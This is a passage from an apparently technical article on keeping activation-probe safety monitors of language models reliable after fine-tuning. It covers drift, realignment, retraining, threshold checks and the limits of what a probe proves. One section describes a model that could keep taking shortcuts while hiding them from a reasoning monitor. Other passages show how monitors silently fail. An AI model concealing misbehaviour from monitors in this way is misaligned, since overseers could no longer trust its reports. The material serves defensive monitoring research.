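old activation ≈ A · new activation

The old probe then runs on the converted activations. Duan tried this on 216 cells and repaired all 111 that were stale enough to need it. The standard for success was lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass with 0.71. But typical results were much better. The personal-information probes, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Matrices fitted to wrongly paired activations made the probes worse, so the improvement depends on a real correspondence between the models.

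Realignment often leaves the threshold wrong, however. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of matrix on 27 updates and fine-tuning runs. With a general matrix, fitted with a penalty on large entries, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With a matrix restricted to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13. The AUROC did not reflect these errors. One possible cause, which the study did not establish, is that a penalised fit tends to pull its predictions toward the average, and a modest loss of spread is enough to stop a monitor with a strict threshold from firing.

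The operator can also retrain the probe on the new model. In 42 cells that Duan examined, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Retraining requires labelled examples and a new threshold, and the operator has to validate the retrained probe as a new monitor.

Bakker and Louizos try to avoid the need for repair. Their probe never sees the activations themselves. It sees the angle between the activation for a new input, u, and the activation for each of several hundred fixed examples, or anchors, v:

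angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

After an update, the operator runs the anchors through the new model and measures the angles. If the update has only rotated all the activations, the angles are unchanged and the probe still works. In the researchers' fine-tuned Qwen models, these probes kept more of their AUROC than standard ones. The operator still needs to check the threshold, because when the researchers moved such probes between models, the share of positive cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell by more than the AUROC suggested.

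### What a stale probe proves

Suppose one neuron in a layer encodes how harmful a request is, and a probe reads this neuron. Fine-tuning moves the signal to a second neuron, and the next layer adjusts its weights to read it there. The model computes exactly what it did before, but the probe's AUROC falls to 0.5. A probe can therefore fail even when the mechanism hasn't changed, and in this case retraining it would fully restore its performance.

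Most of the loss in monitor performance after fine-tuning seems to be due to representation drift of this kind. The success of retraining is one piece of evidence. Duan also fitted one matrix for each model, update and layer, without using any monitor's labels, and those matrices repaired monitors for different properties. That would be surprising if fine-tuning had erased the information each monitor needs. Drift also fits the evidence that fine-tuning often keeps much of a model's old circuitry.

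Drift sometimes explains only part of a probe's loss of accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. They gave it lists that paired names with tasks and trained probes to read which task belonged to a given name. A probe fitted to the starting model fell from 86.4% accuracy to 71.4%. One refitted at every checkpoint fell to 79.2%, so refitting recovered only about half the loss. The rest of the information may have disappeared or become harder for a linear probe to read. The model's own recall got worse over the same training, so its behaviour changed too.

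Even after a full recovery, the mechanism may have changed, because two algorithms can leave the same information in the same layer, where a linear probe can read it. Bakker and Louizos trained the anchor-based probes on one model and used them on others that different companies had trained independently. The probes kept an average of between 85% and 99% of their AUROC above chance, depending on the task, but few people would conclude from this that the models share circuits.

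A frozen probe can also stay accurate because it reads information the model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the activations at those positions did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. A monitor in the last layer could therefore stay accurate even if the mechanism changed completely, while one in the middle layers might never have been accurate enough to use.

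The gap also exists in language models. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the activations behind a truthfulness probe into sparse-autoencoder features. Intervening on features chosen partly by how active they were reversed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases. Intervening on the features that best matched the probe's direction reversed it only about a third as often.

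A probe may partly detect properties that don't depend on the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can pick up a property that merely correlates with its target, as word frequency does with parts of speech. Tsatsos tested for this with a classifier given only the characters in the prompt. On the second test set, its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes. The prompt's wording stays the same when the model is updated, so a probe that relies on wording may still work even if the mechanism has changed.

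This could happen with refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three training methods to teach the same base models to refuse harmful requests, and found that the method changed which components produce the refusal. In one Llama model, an attention head had the largest effect after ordinary supervised training, while an MLP layer had the largest effect after training on written reasoning. Duan's refusal-compliance probes hardly changed, but they detect whether a request is unsafe, and the model may represent that in much the same way however it produces a refusal. If a model has redundant circuits, a probe on one of them can also stay accurate after the model starts relying on another.

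Almost nobody has checked the same updates for both a stale probe and a new mechanism, so we don't know how often the two occur together. The nearest case is *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested frozen probes after fine-tuning that removed refusals. The probes mostly kept a high AUROC, but their thresholds often failed. Patching in one layer's activations from the original model restored refusal. The fine-tuned models changed their answers, so the study doesn't cover a familiar task done in a new way, but it does show that a probe can still rank inputs well after an important change to the model.

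### Monitors that read text

A monitor that reads a model's words instead of its activations isn't affected by drift in the activations, but the relation between what the model writes and what it does can change too. Suppose a developer trains a model with a penalty whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might then take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them.

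A monitor that searches the reasoning for shortcuts would show an improvement in both cases. To tell the cases apart, its operator would need another way to identify shortcuts, such as checking the finished work. Similarly, activation monitors need to be tested on cases labelled by something other than the monitor.

### A maintenance routine

Before any update, the operator should store a few thousand harmless prompts that resemble real use, a smaller set of labelled harmful ones, and a copy of the old model. With those in hand, the checks take little work:

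1. After every fine-tuning run or new release, score the harmless prompts with the new model and count how many reach the old threshold. Do the same after a change of prompt format. Quantization has been much safer for the ranking, so a spot check may be enough there. If the true rate is still 1%, then 20 or more alarms in 1,000 fresh prompts would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time.
2. Score the labelled harmful prompts and record the share caught at the old threshold as well as the AUROC. Keep the results for each type of request separate, because an average can hide a type that the monitor now misses.
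3. If the AUROC has held up and only the rates have moved, set a new threshold on half of the harmless prompts and confirm the false-positive rate on the other half. Then check again how many harmful prompts the monitor catches.
4. If the AUROC has fallen, try realignment and set a new threshold on the realigned scores. Retrain the probe with labelled examples if that doesn't restore detection.
5. If the case for trusting the monitor depends on how the model does the task, run transfer tests or patching on the old and new models as well. A monitor that passes the first four steps may be reading a model that now works differently.
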